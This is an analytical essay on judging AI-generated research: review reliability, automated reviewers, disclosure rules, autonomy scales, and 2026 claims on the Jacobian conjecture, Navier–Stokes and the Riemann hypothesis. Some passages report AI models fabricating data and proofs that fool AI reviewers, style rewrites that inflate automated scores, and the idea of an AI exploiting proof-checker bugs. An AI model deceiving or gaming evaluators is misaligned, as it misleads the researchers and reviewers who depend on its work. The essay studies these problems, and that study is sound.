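| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | About 50% | About 51% |

The last row looks much worse than the second because both committees rejected most papers, so most of their agreement was about rejections. The 2021 figure for disagreement is also slightly too low, because it counts as agreement 118 papers that were withdrawn after their authors saw the first reviews. Excluding those papers, the committees disagreed on 27%.

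The committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021 they could single out an accepted paper for a talk or a "spotlight". One committee singled out 29 papers and the other 25, with only three in common. Random choice would have given about one. Each of the six papers that one committee picked for a talk got only an ordinary poster from the other. In 26 of the committees' 48 spotlight choices, the other committee rejected the paper.

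Beygelzimer and colleagues later showed the senior reviewers both sets of reviews and asked why the decisions differed. In 48% of responses, the reviewers called the paper borderline. In another 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% did they think the other committee had been right. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or close earlier work that the other had missed. Some authors also put more effort into answering the more favorable set of reviews, which may have exaggerated the disagreement.

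Referees at mathematics journals have more time, usually read one paper at a time and have to follow the proof, so two sets of referees at Annals would probably agree more often about whether a paper is correct. It is less clear that they would agree more about its importance, which matters more to the decision because nearly every paper with a real chance at Annals is already correct.

### Whether scores and prizes predict influence

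If judges disagree but are right on average, the papers they score highly should tend to matter more later. Cortes and Lawrence looked up citations seven years after the 2014 conference. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' average score and the logarithm of the citation count was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

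Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. That is a bit harsh, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and so little variation weakens any correlation between score and citations. Still, a reviewer's stated confidence predicted the citations of accepted papers better than the score did, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers confident and attracts readers.

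Prizes match a paper's later influence somewhat better. *CausalCite* (2023) compared 74 winners of best-paper awards with 370 other papers from the same AI conferences, using a measure of how much a paper influenced later research. The correlation between winning and influence was 0.35. It was 0.64 for "test of time" awards, but conferences give these years after publication, when committees can see which papers became influential. *Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?* (Church, Chandrasekar and colleagues, 2024) found that a paper's early citations predict its later ones better than its venue does. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) found that authors' rankings of their own papers also predict citations better than reviewers' scores do, though authors might rank less honestly if something depended on the result.

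### What one acceptance is worth

Cortes and Lawrence also fitted a simple model to about 6,000 review scores on a ten-point scale. It splits each score into three parts:

score = quality that reviewers agree on + the reviewer's general severity + the reviewer's personal opinion of this paper.

The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for severity, about half the variation in scores is opinion that other reviewers don't share. If one reviewer scores a paper two points above the average, the best estimate is that the paper is about one point better than average, since 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27) is close to one half. If three reviewers' scores average two points above, the estimate rises to 1.5 points.

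An acceptance is even weaker evidence if nobody knows how many papers the author submitted. In 2021, a paper rejected by one committee had a 15% chance of being accepted by the other. A company that submitted twenty such papers could expect about three acceptances and might announce only those. One acceptance at a selective venue is therefore decent evidence that a paper isn't bad, but it does little to show that the paper is among the best of its year.

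### How automated reviewers work

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, built the AI Scientist, a system that writes complete machine learning papers. One of its papers scored well enough for acceptance at a workshop. They needed to grade many more papers than they could ask people to read, so they gave a language model the NeurIPS guidelines and asked it for scores, a list of strengths and weaknesses, and a decision. The model reviewed each paper five times, then took the role of area chair, the person who weighs up the reviews at a conference, and made a final decision based on all five.

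They tested this reviewer by comparing its decisions with the real ones for papers submitted to ICLR, another leading conference, which publishes its reviews. One set of 1,000 papers dated from 2017 to 2024, so the model's training data might have included the decisions. Another set came from 2025, after the training data ended.

Plain accuracy is a poor measure here. A reviewer that rejected everything would be right about 65% of the older papers, and the automated reviewer had exactly the same accuracy. Lu and colleagues therefore also report *balanced accuracy*, which gives the accepted and rejected papers equal weight:

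balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of accepted papers that it accepts + share of rejected papers that it rejects).

Rejecting every paper or flipping a coin now scores 50%. The automated reviewer scored ½ × (83% + 55%) = 69% on the older papers and ½ × (83% + 48%) = 66% on those from 2025. When Lu and colleagues used one 2021 NeurIPS committee's decisions to predict the other's, that committee also scored 66%. They describe the automated reviewer as comparable to people.

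The two 66% figures reflect opposite errors. The human committee accepted only 48% of the papers that the other committee had accepted, and 17% of those that the other had rejected. The automated reviewer accepted 52% of the rejected papers. Suppose 10 of 100 AI papers deserve acceptance. The automated reviewer would accept about 8 of them and 47 of the other 90, so only 15% of its acceptances would be deserved. At the human committee's rates, the share would be 24%. Both shares are low, but acceptance by the automated reviewer is weaker evidence that a paper is good.

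Balanced accuracy also treats the conference's decisions as correct, although a second committee would have replaced about half the accepted papers. It covers only acceptance and rejection, so it doesn't show whether a reviewer can pick out the best papers. Lu and colleagues also measured it on papers submitted by people, then used the reviewer on papers written by machines. They report that the AI Scientist's papers get better with each generation of models. That is probably true, but the scores would also rise if newer models only wrote in a style that the reviewer scores highly.

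### Fabricated and machine-polished papers

Some evidence supports this worry. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, had GPT-5 write machine learning papers without running experiments. It invented the data and used tricks such as claiming extraordinary improvements over earlier methods, choosing flattering comparisons and hiding gaps in proofs. Three OpenAI models then reviewed the papers. Jiang and colleagues set the acceptance threshold so that these reviewers would accept about the same share of real ICLR submissions as the conference did (32%). The reviewers accepted between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers, depending on the trick, and claiming extraordinary improvements worked best. The paper's headline acceptance rate of 82% comes from a lower threshold.

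The AI reviewers often flagged problems in a paper and still gave it a high score. Jiang and colleagues then told them to look specifically for fabrication in a set of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers. The share of papers that drew concerns from at least one reviewer rose from 57% to 86%, but the acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44%. The best of the three models correctly classified papers as real or fabricated 67% of the time, and the other two did about as well as guessing. All three models are now old, and none could run code or search the literature, so a current system would probably do better.

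Rewriting a paper can also raise its scores from AI reviewers, without hidden instructions or breaking any conference's rules. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a paper's source file and an AI review of it and asked for a rewrite. A single rewrite, which changed the style but not the science, raised scores by an average of 0.45 points. *LLM-REVal* (2025) reports that scores rose with the share of a paper that a language model had polished, and *Style over Substance?* (2026) also found that wording affects automated reviews when the research content stays the same.

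A detection program labelled 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as written by AI. Baumann and colleagues took the papers that had both human and AI reviews and measured how often an accepted paper had a higher average score than a rejected one. This happened 82% of the time with human reviews and 71% with AI reviews. The comparison may somewhat favour human reviewers, because the officials who made the decisions could have discounted reviews that looked machine-made. In a smaller test on 60 papers, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but at only 0.15 with human scores. Asking several AI reviewers is therefore much less useful than asking several people, because AI reviewers tend to make the same mistakes as each other.

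AI reviewers are also generous. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) counted phrases such as "highly recommend" and "significant contribution" in reviews of ICLR papers. They appeared in 94% of reviews by a Llama model (47 of 50), compared with 23% of human reviews (44 of 192). A GPT model was much closer to the human rate, at 32% (16 of 50).

Machine-written papers may still do poorly at real conferences. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) used several years of data from leading conferences. The most common score was 3 for papers written with a language model's help and 6 for papers written by people alone. The model-assisted papers may have been worse, or reviewers may have marked them down for sounding like a machine. These explanations are hard to separate using observational data.

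### What a formal proof settles

Once the proof checker Lean has accepted a mathematical proof, referees don't need to look for gaps in it. They still have to judge whether the formal statement is the intended one, whether the result is new, and whether it matters.

A small slip can make a formal statement nearly worthless. The unit-distance disproof gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs at distance 1, for arbitrarily large n and one *fixed* δ > 0. If someone wrote instead that for arbitrarily large n there is *some* δ > 0 that works, δ could change with n, and an ordinary square grid would prove the statement. A grid of n points has about 2n such pairs, or roughly n^1.05 for a million points and n^1.025 for a trillion. The exponent stays above 1 but shrinks towards it as n grows. Lean would accept a proof of either statement, and the two look very similar on the page.

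In October 2025, an OpenAI manager mistakenly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found solutions already in the literature. Bloom explained that "open" on his website means only that he doesn't know of a solution. A formal version of those proofs would have been valid, even though the results weren't new.

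Formal checking would still prevent many embarrassing errors. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them, because a sign error in one affected the other two, and revised 14 more. Lean would catch a sign error, but it can't detect a missing citation, and OpenAI had to correct citations too. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), on a meeting of 32 mathematicians at Harvard that month, similarly recommends that formal proof "supplement existing mathematical practice", with experts in each subject guiding the libraries on which the proofs depend.

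### The Advisory Group's disclosure rules

Judges also need to know how a paper came about. In September 2026 OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members, who include Gowers and Wood, are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions.

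The group asked mathematicians for their views, received more than 600 replies and published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) on 29 September. If a mathematician fully understands an AI-assisted result and takes responsibility for it, the usual customs apply: a preprint, a journal submission and talks. For results that nobody yet understands, the group asks the company to

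- search the literature for related ideas and cite them, even if the model found them independently;
- have a model rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary paper;
- deposit the papers in a repository that no AI company controls and that records later changes;
- publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost of computing;
- formalise the proofs as far as possible, and otherwise state how much of each a computer has checked;
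- explain how it chose the problems and, for a large release, how many comparable ones the model failed to solve.

It also wants the companies to pay mathematicians, through independent institutions, to work out what the results mean. It asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use, so these rules cover a practice the group would prefer to end.

The prompts and the number of failures matter most when judging the claim about autonomous papers. Judges need the prompts to tell how much mathematical help the model had, and the number of failures to tell whether the system is reliable or was just lucky.

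OpenAI followed part of this advice a week later. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI released summaries of some of the reasoning, estimates of the computing used, and the number of problems posed (roughly 4,000). But it put the papers in its own GitHub repository, and according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*, it withheld the prompts and the model's name. Outsiders can therefore estimate the share of successes but must rely on the company's account of how little guidance the model received.

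### A worked protocol

A fair test of "Annals level" could combine a panel with a blind comparison. Here is a design for number theory, again supposing that Annals published ten papers in that field in 2025.

1. *AI papers.* The organisers draw ten at random from everything the system presents as finished, so that the company can't pick its favourites. Nobody publishes or announces them before the judging ends.
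2. *Correctness.* A formal proof or a specialist referee settles this first. If any of the ten has a serious error, the system fails.
3. *Controls.* The ten Annals papers serve as the human comparison. The organisers remove names and acknowledgements and typeset all twenty papers alike.
4. *Judges.* They pair each AI paper with a human one, and three number theorists read both without talking to each other. Each gives both papers a score from 1 to 10 for novelty, significance and explanation together. This takes 30 judges and 60 readings.
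5. *Decision.* The system passes if its average score is at most 0.75 points below the human average.

The variances from NeurIPS give a rough error rate. A judge's general severity cancels out, because the same person scores both papers in a pair. The AI papers are a sample of what the system can do, so their true quality varies, with variance 1.28. The human papers add no such term, since they are the whole reference class. Each judge's personal opinion enters twice, once for each paper, and averages out over three judges. The variance of the difference between the two averages is therefore

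(1.28 + 2 × 1.27/3) / 10 ≈ 0.21,

and its standard deviation is about 0.46 points. A system whose papers are truly as good as the human ones would fail about 5% of the time, and one whose papers are on average 1.5 points worse would pass about 5% of the time. One that is a single point worse would still pass 29% of the time. By the same reckoning, one judge who read one paper and applied the same cut-off would get the 5% cases wrong about a third of the time. Using six judges for each pair would lower the 5% only to about 3.5%, because much of the remaining uncertainty comes from having just ten AI papers.

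These figures are probably a little optimistic. Cortes and Lawrence's model implies that the average scores of two three-person committees should correlate at about 0.75, but in the 2014 experiment the correlation was 0.55. (They compare 0.55 with 0.50, but that is the model's value for two single reviewers.) Reviewers on the same committee may have influenced each other, so some of their agreement may not have been about the paper. Adjusting for this raises the 5% to about 7%. Number theorists might also agree more or less than machine learning reviewers do.

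A greater danger is that the blinding fails. Most number theorists will have heard of the ten Annals papers, so the organisers would have to find judges in neighbouring specialities and replace anyone who recognises a paper. At the end, judges should also guess which paper in each pair the AI wrote. If they guess right much more than half the time, a shared prejudice could have shifted all their scores in the same direction, and adding judges wouldn't correct that.

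Judging the papers would cost $240,000 if each reading takes 40 hours and a number theorist's time is worth $100 an hour. That is nearly a quarter of the most the ten AI papers could cost under the bet.

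## What counts as working autonomously

Readers can't tell from a finished paper who supplied its ideas, and people use the word "autonomous" loosely. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* attributes OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result to "10,000 autonomous AI agents" directed by the company's mathematicians. In software, an agent is autonomous if it chooses its own next action, such as running a search or some code. The bet has a stricter requirement that nobody guide the content of the research, so an agent that chose every action for a week but followed an expert's plan would not qualify.

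### Autonomy at each stage

People often help with one part of a paper and leave another to the AI, so it makes sense to assess autonomy separately for each stage.

| Stage | The AI is autonomous if | It is not if |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | It decides which question to work on | A person poses the question |
| Finding the idea | It comes up with the approach that makes a solution possible | A person suggests a method, an analogy or the likely answer |
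| Carrying it out | It completes the proof, calculation or experiment | A person fills a gap or works out a hard case |
| Checking | It finds and repairs its own errors | A person points out an error and sends the work back |
| Writing | It produces the text that readers get, including the credits | A person rewrites the argument or traces the earlier literature |
| Selecting what to release | It decides which results are finished and worth showing | A person picks the good ones out of a larger pile |

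Under the bet, a person can presumably pose the problem, but the AI has to find the idea and carry it out by itself. The terms don't explicitly cover writing or release, but a system that needs an expert for either hasn't really produced a paper on its own. The ten OpenAI manuscripts of August 2026 fall short at the writing stage because people prepared them with the model's help.

Human selection is easy to overlook. If a model produces a thousand proofs and a mathematician finds the three good ones, the mathematician has done work that most people couldn't do. No expert is needed if the company releases every proof or uses Lean to sort them.

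### DeepMind's scale

The most detailed published scale comes from a team at Google DeepMind. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, rate each AI-assisted result for autonomy and, separately, for mathematical significance. The autonomy levels are

- *H, primarily human*: people supply the core mathematics, and the AI does minor jobs such as literature searches;
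- *C, collaboration*: people and the AI both contribute something essential;
- *A, essentially autonomous*: the AI generates the core mathematics without essential human intervention.

The significance scale runs from 0 to 4. A level 0 result is no harder than a contest problem or a student exercise, and a level 1 result is new but too minor for a paper. Level 2 covers nearly everything that respectable journals publish. Level 3 is for results that belong in one of the five leading general journals, including Annals of Mathematics, and level 4 is for landmarks such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

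The team rates its best autonomous result, a paper on eigenweights, A2. Eigenweights are constants in a formula from arithmetic geometry. Three mathematicians who needed them had calculated some examples but had no general method. DeepMind's research agent, Aletheia, found one using techniques from algebraic combinatorics that the three didn't know. Aletheia drafts a solution, checks it in ordinary language and revises it until it passes the check or the attempts run out.

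Feng and colleagues document the exchange on a "human-AI interaction card". A person asked for the eigenweights of one family of symmetry groups, got a correct solution, and then asked about two more families in turn. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives Aletheia more credit for the same work, saying it completed the whole process "entirely independently", from understanding the problem onwards. That omits the person who knew which constants were worth calculating. But the prompts evidently didn't reveal the method, because another DeepMind agent with the same underlying model failed on all three families.

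The same letter can cover very different divisions of work between people and AI. In one C2 paper, on an inequality about networks, Aletheia supplied the outline and the crucial ideas, and two mathematicians turned them into a rigorous proof. A paper in which the people had the ideas and the AI did the labour could also get a C.

Other scales set the top level much lower. At the highest level of autonomy in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), the researcher brings a question or some initial ideas, along with a plan that lists failed approaches and promising directions. The agent then works alone for hours or days. A project at that level could still break the terms of the bet.

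The bet requires roughly A3 on DeepMind's scale. The match on autonomy isn't exact, because the bet's condition is "no *detailed* guidance" and level A's is "no *essential* intervention". A hint like "Look for a counterexample" isn't detailed but may be what makes the proof possible, so a result that relied on it could satisfy the bet and fail level A. In March 2026, Feng and colleagues wrote that no autonomous result they knew of had come close to level 3. OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture two months later.

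### Authorship, checking and reliability

Readers can't tell from the human names on a piece of work how much of the thinking people did. Tony Feng is the sole author of the eigenweights paper, although Aletheia generated all of its mathematics. The DeepMind team's mathematicians wrote the final versions of all their papers themselves, on the principle that only people can be accountable for what a paper contains. Human names are also on the Hadamard matrices of August 2026, which are square arrays of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), three people "assisted by Claude" found them for all twelve missing sizes below 2,000, including 668, the smallest.

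A result is no less autonomous if humans check it at the end. A referee who confirms that a doctoral student's proof is correct hasn't helped to write it, but one who finds a gap and explains how to close it has. The work also stays autonomous when software such as Lean or Aletheia's own checker sends errors back, however many rounds it takes.

First Proof, a set of ten research problems that eleven mathematicians released in February 2026, shows how carefully human help has to be reported. Aletheia got six right by majority verdict of the experts consulted. Its operators pasted in the problem statements unchanged and applied a fixed filter to the output. An internal OpenAI model got about five. Feng and colleagues at DeepMind, a competitor, report that OpenAI acknowledged that people had guided the model but didn't disclose how. Without knowing what the guidance was, nobody can say whether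 the two scores are comparable.

Reliability is a separate matter. DeepMind gave Aletheia 700 of Erdős's problems that a website listed as open. It returned 212 candidate answers, of which people could grade 200. Only 13 correctly answered the question Erdős meant, and several of those answers were already in the literature. Another 50 were valid but answered an unintended reading of the problem, often a trivial one. Feng and colleagues rate the new solutions as autonomous and the study as a whole as "semi-autonomous". The first rating seems right for the ideas, but people had to find the new solutions among the failures.

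### A test with a novice

One way to tell whether an expert's help mattered is to ask if someone without expertise, giving the same inputs, would have got the same result.

Taken literally, the test is too easy to pass, because anyone who types the same words into the same model will get much the same answer, even if the words contain the whole idea of the proof. The novice has to be able to *come up with* the inputs. Here, a novice is someone who can use the software and copy a problem from a public list but can't judge the mathematics. She can write "try again" or "check this in Lean", but not "this looks like Stepanov's method", and she can't notice that the third of ten failed attempts was nearly right.

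A novice might also succeed less often. Suppose each attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p when an expert writes the inputs and q when a novice does. The expected spending per success is then c/p for the expert and c/q for the novice, so the expertise reduces the cost by a factor of

p / q.

If an attempt costs $5,000 and succeeds one time in five for the expert but one time in fifty for the novice, the expert spends $25,000 per success on average and the novice $250,000. In this example, the AI can do the research without an expert, but on the stricter reading of the bet's $100,000 limit, it costs too much.

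Experiments like this are rare. Alpöge's trial in August came fairly close: Anthropic's model Fable solved five of OpenAI's ten problems from a generic prompt that a novice could have written. But OpenAI had just shown that all ten were solvable, and a novice picking an open problem wouldn't know whether it could be solved.

### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes in several numbers and returns equally many, each calculated by a polynomial. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. This is easy to show with one variable, because the determinant is the slope, and a polynomial with a constant nonzero slope is a straight line such as 2x + 3, which can be reversed. With more variables,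 the conjecture was neither proved nor disproved for 87 years. Several attempted proofs turned out to contain subtle errors, according to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula*.

In July 2026 Alpöge posted a counterexample on X. It sends (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

2x − 3x²y − x³z.

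The determinant is −2 everywhere. But the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse, which would have to send one point to three places. The original two-dimensional version of the conjecture is still open.

NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939* (2026) reports that a friend brought up the conjecture and Alpöge asked Claude Fable 5 to work on it while he watched the World Cup final. A novice could probably have done the same, because the conjecture was on a well-known list of major problems and the model had been publicly available for some weeks. The novice could also have checked the result, since ordinary algebra software can confirm the determinant and the three points. The model therefore seems to have come up with the idea autonomously, unless Alpöge specified in his prompt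 what kind of map to try.

The case is much weaker as a *paper*, since Alpöge released a formula in a social media post. It's also unclear how many other famous conjectures people had already tried on Fable without success.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Millennium Prize Problem is to determine whether a flow that starts smooth can break down, with speeds that grow without bound in a finite time. Of its four official versions, A and B require a proof that the flow stays smooth, while C and D require an example of a breakdown, in which a smooth outside force may push the fluid.

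On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to C and D. The company's account, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), describes the work as follows:

1. On 1 September, staff heard rumours that two Millennium problems had fallen. They set groups of agents to work on all the open ones and on some easier problems. Separate groups got different versions of each problem, and together these covered every version.
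2. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems in about 50 hours. They showed that fluids without viscosity, which obey the Euler equations, can break down even without an outside force.
3. Staff decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution.
4. Staff later used the coding agent Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group, and passed them on in new prompts.
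5. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the solution some 88 hours after the launch. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version.

OpenAI writes that the successful group "was guided in such a way". Whether that guidance was mathematical depends on what the prompts in the fourth step contained. OpenAI says that the prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results, and that nobody had to guess whether to look for a proof or a breakdown because all four versions were covered. If that is accurate, people managed the project without contributing mathematical ideas, and the work probably satisfies the bet's wording on autonomy.

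The novice test gives a less favourable answer. A novice could have followed a simple rule, such as moving all the agents to whichever big problem most resembles the first easier one they solve. But somebody with expertise had to choose the easier problems, and a list without the Euler equations might not have led to a solution. In any case, the budget was far outside the bet's terms. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The 130 billion output tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $2.6 million at an illustrative $20 per million tokens.

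Buckmaster and Alpöge worked differently, using several models, including Claude and OpenAI's, over most of a year. They released their results on the same day as OpenAI. Buckmaster credits the basic idea to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had already made fluids break down by applying rough forces. He and Alpöge extended this to smooth forces, for the Euler equations among others. Their work is a clear C on DeepMind's scale, because a novice wouldn't have known which research programme to start from or how to judge a year of partial results.

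The dispute over priority also bears on autonomy. OpenAI acknowledges that the pair were first to solve the Euler problem with a smooth force, and says that its staff and agents saw none of their work before it was released. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI mathematician, told reporters that the company had not used the pair's prompts or proofs, according to Scientific American. The magazine adds that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs, but OpenAI maintains that the proofs "differ significantly". The company concedes that it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models.

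If a model learned the approach from their drafts during training, then people supplied the idea even though nobody put it in a prompt. There's no evidence that this happened, but outsiders can't rule it out. Publishing the prompts wouldn't settle the question, because the help would have come during training.

Hindustan Times reports that Buckmaster accused Bubeck of pressing him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic, and that Bubeck called the allegation "false and inflammatory". On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a Navier–Stokes result stronger than OpenAI's, according to Understanding AI. Few people noticed, because Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day.

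### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler setting, where the problem comes down to counting the points on a curve. He constructed a polynomial that vanishes at every one of those points, several times over. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so if it vanishes M times at each of N points, then

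N ≤ D / M.

The more times the polynomial vanishes at each point, the tighter the limit on N. Repeated vanishing means that the polynomial's derivatives are also zero there, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a derivative, so mathematicians had been unable to carry the argument over to the primes.

In the letter that thezvi excerpts, Alpöge writes that the ideas in his starting toy problem led "us" to replace repeated vanishing with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed the chain's length, which is about √X links for a sum over the primes up to X, or about 1,000 links when X = 1,000,000. Alpöge describes this as one of tens of such contributions.

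It isn't entirely clear who thought of the chain. Hindustan Times credits Alpöge, but he uses the word "us", which doesn't settle the question. He admits that he isn't an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". He is the only human witness, and his account is better evidence of what he contributed than of what Claude did.

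The work took about six weeks. In his timeline, published in HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), he began in earnest on 6 October, tried several approaches and had the breakthrough on 15 November. A day later the argument covered the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a broader statement that many other theorems depend on.

#### What the checks established

The Lean files were public, so others could test them immediately. HeadTopics reports that Andrew Sutherland compiled all 175,187 of them. He confirmed that the final theorem is the Riemann hypothesis as Lean's library Mathlib defines it, and that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. Independent proof checkers also accepted the proof, one in just over three minutes. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks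 and found no errors.

Lean itself could have a bug. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that earlier bugs had allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such a flaw. He still expected the proof to stand. The Lean and Mathlib communities' checks largely address this concern. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers the communities used come with formal proofs that the checkers can't accept an incorrect argument. It would now be very surprising if the theorem turned out to be false.

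The checks don't show why the proof works, and they can't establish how much credit Alpöge and Claude each deserve. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the announcement didn't name the version of Claude.

#### What mathematicians thought

The critics mostly objected to the missing explanation. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the release "doesn't answer it at all", as The Algorithmic Bridge reports. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it.

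James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, was more enthusiastic. Before the checks were complete, he put the chance that the proof was correct at 98 or 99 percent, in a news report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces. He thought it could rank among "the absolute pinnacles of mathematical results" once people understood it. Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, spoke of "historic significance". Terence Tao expected the proof to take time to digest but noted that there is at least a human author to consult. That may help less than usual, because Alpöge has yet to learn much of the argument.

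These judgments are compatible. Maynard praises a theorem that he expects people to understand eventually, and Radziwiłł complains that nobody understands it yet.

#### Whether the proof was autonomous

Litt's exception for the Riemann hypothesis covers only an autonomous proof. This proof wasn't autonomous at the stage of finding the idea, because a novice couldn't have given Claude the guidance that Alpöge did. Steven Strogatz of Cornell, an outside observer, compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". He also thought that Alpöge had clearly played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore.

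Even if Claude did nearly all the work, no clean experiment can now show whether it would have found the starting point by itself. Feng and colleagues describe research problems as "single use", because once a solution is online, a model may look it up or learn it in training. If a future model proves the Riemann hypothesis from a one-line prompt, it will have had 17 million lines of relevant material available.

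A smaller result from August has a better claim to autonomy. A member of Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased research version of Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude couldn't prove the hypothesis, but it found a new theorem about the zeros of the zeta function. According to Anthropic, Claude then offered to write the findings up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist validate them. Two of the company's mathematicians examined the work only afterwards. On this account, a novice could have made the request, and Claude chose the problem it solved. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* stressed that the hypothesis was no closer to a proof, but called the result AI's first major advance on the distribution of the primes. The result is still far smaller than Litt's exception requires.

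### Who chooses the question

In nearly all these cases a person supplied the question, and people disagree about how much that matters. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) says the core of research is the ability "to recognize which questions matter", and that this is still deeply human. On that view, an AI that answers other people's questions does the more mechanical part of the job. The usual reply is that supervisors often give doctoral students their problems, and nobody concludes that the supervisor wrote the thesis. DeepMind's scale is consistent with this reply, since a result can reach level A even if people posed the question. The bet in effect treats such results the same way.

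The expertise needed to pose a question varies widely. Anyone can find the Riemann hypothesis on a list of open problems, but the eigenweights question arose from three specialists' unfinished work, and hardly anyone else would have known to ask it. Choosing a problem that is probably solvable and worth solving is also a large part of how a good supervisor helps a doctoral student, so the comparison with doctoral students is less favourable to the AI than it looks.

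AI companies can partly make up for poor judgment by trying many problems. DeepMind tried all 700 Erdős problems and OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get its 722 manuscripts, so neither had to know in advance which ones would work. But somebody had to think of the problems first. Famous open questions are easy to collect, whereas a paper that builds a new theory often answers questions its author had to invent. A system that relies on supplied questions could therefore reach Annals level with short solutions to known problems long before it could write the kind of paper Litt says is common in his field.

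Models have begun to propose questions too. After Aletheia solved an Erdős problem, mathematicians proved a broader version and asked Gemini Deep Think for a "meaningful, interesting generalization". It suggested one, with a rough argument for why it should hold. The mathematicians then generalised that statement further and wrote the proof themselves.

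## One success against a repeatable ability

An autonomous solution to one problem shows that an AI system can do such work at least some of the time. How often it can is a separate question, and people who say that AI "can" write research papers may mean any of three things:

- *Once*: a system has produced at least one such paper.
- *At a known rate*: when somebody fixes a list of problems in advance, the system solves a share of them that outsiders can count.
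- *On demand*: the system succeeds on nearly any problem an expert would choose.

The unit-distance disproof is evidence that AI succeeded once. The bet requires more, because Litt understood it as a test of repeatable ability and a proxy for an absolute advantage over top mathematicians. The proxy works only if a system that can write one Annals paper could write most of the others. That is a fair assumption about people, at least within one field, but it seems to have been wrong about AI. According to Litt in August 2026, AI's good work covered a small part of mathematics.

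Vague wording makes it easy to confuse a single success with a repeatable ability. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) makes the deliberately weak claim that some AI tools will soon do some research-level tasks, in some fields, "with some non-trivial success rate". People could accept that claim and still disagree about which tools, tasks and fields it covers, and how high the success rate will be. Measuring that rate requires counting the failures as well as the successes.

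### Selective publication

If a company tries n problems and has a chance p of solving each, the chance that it solves at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

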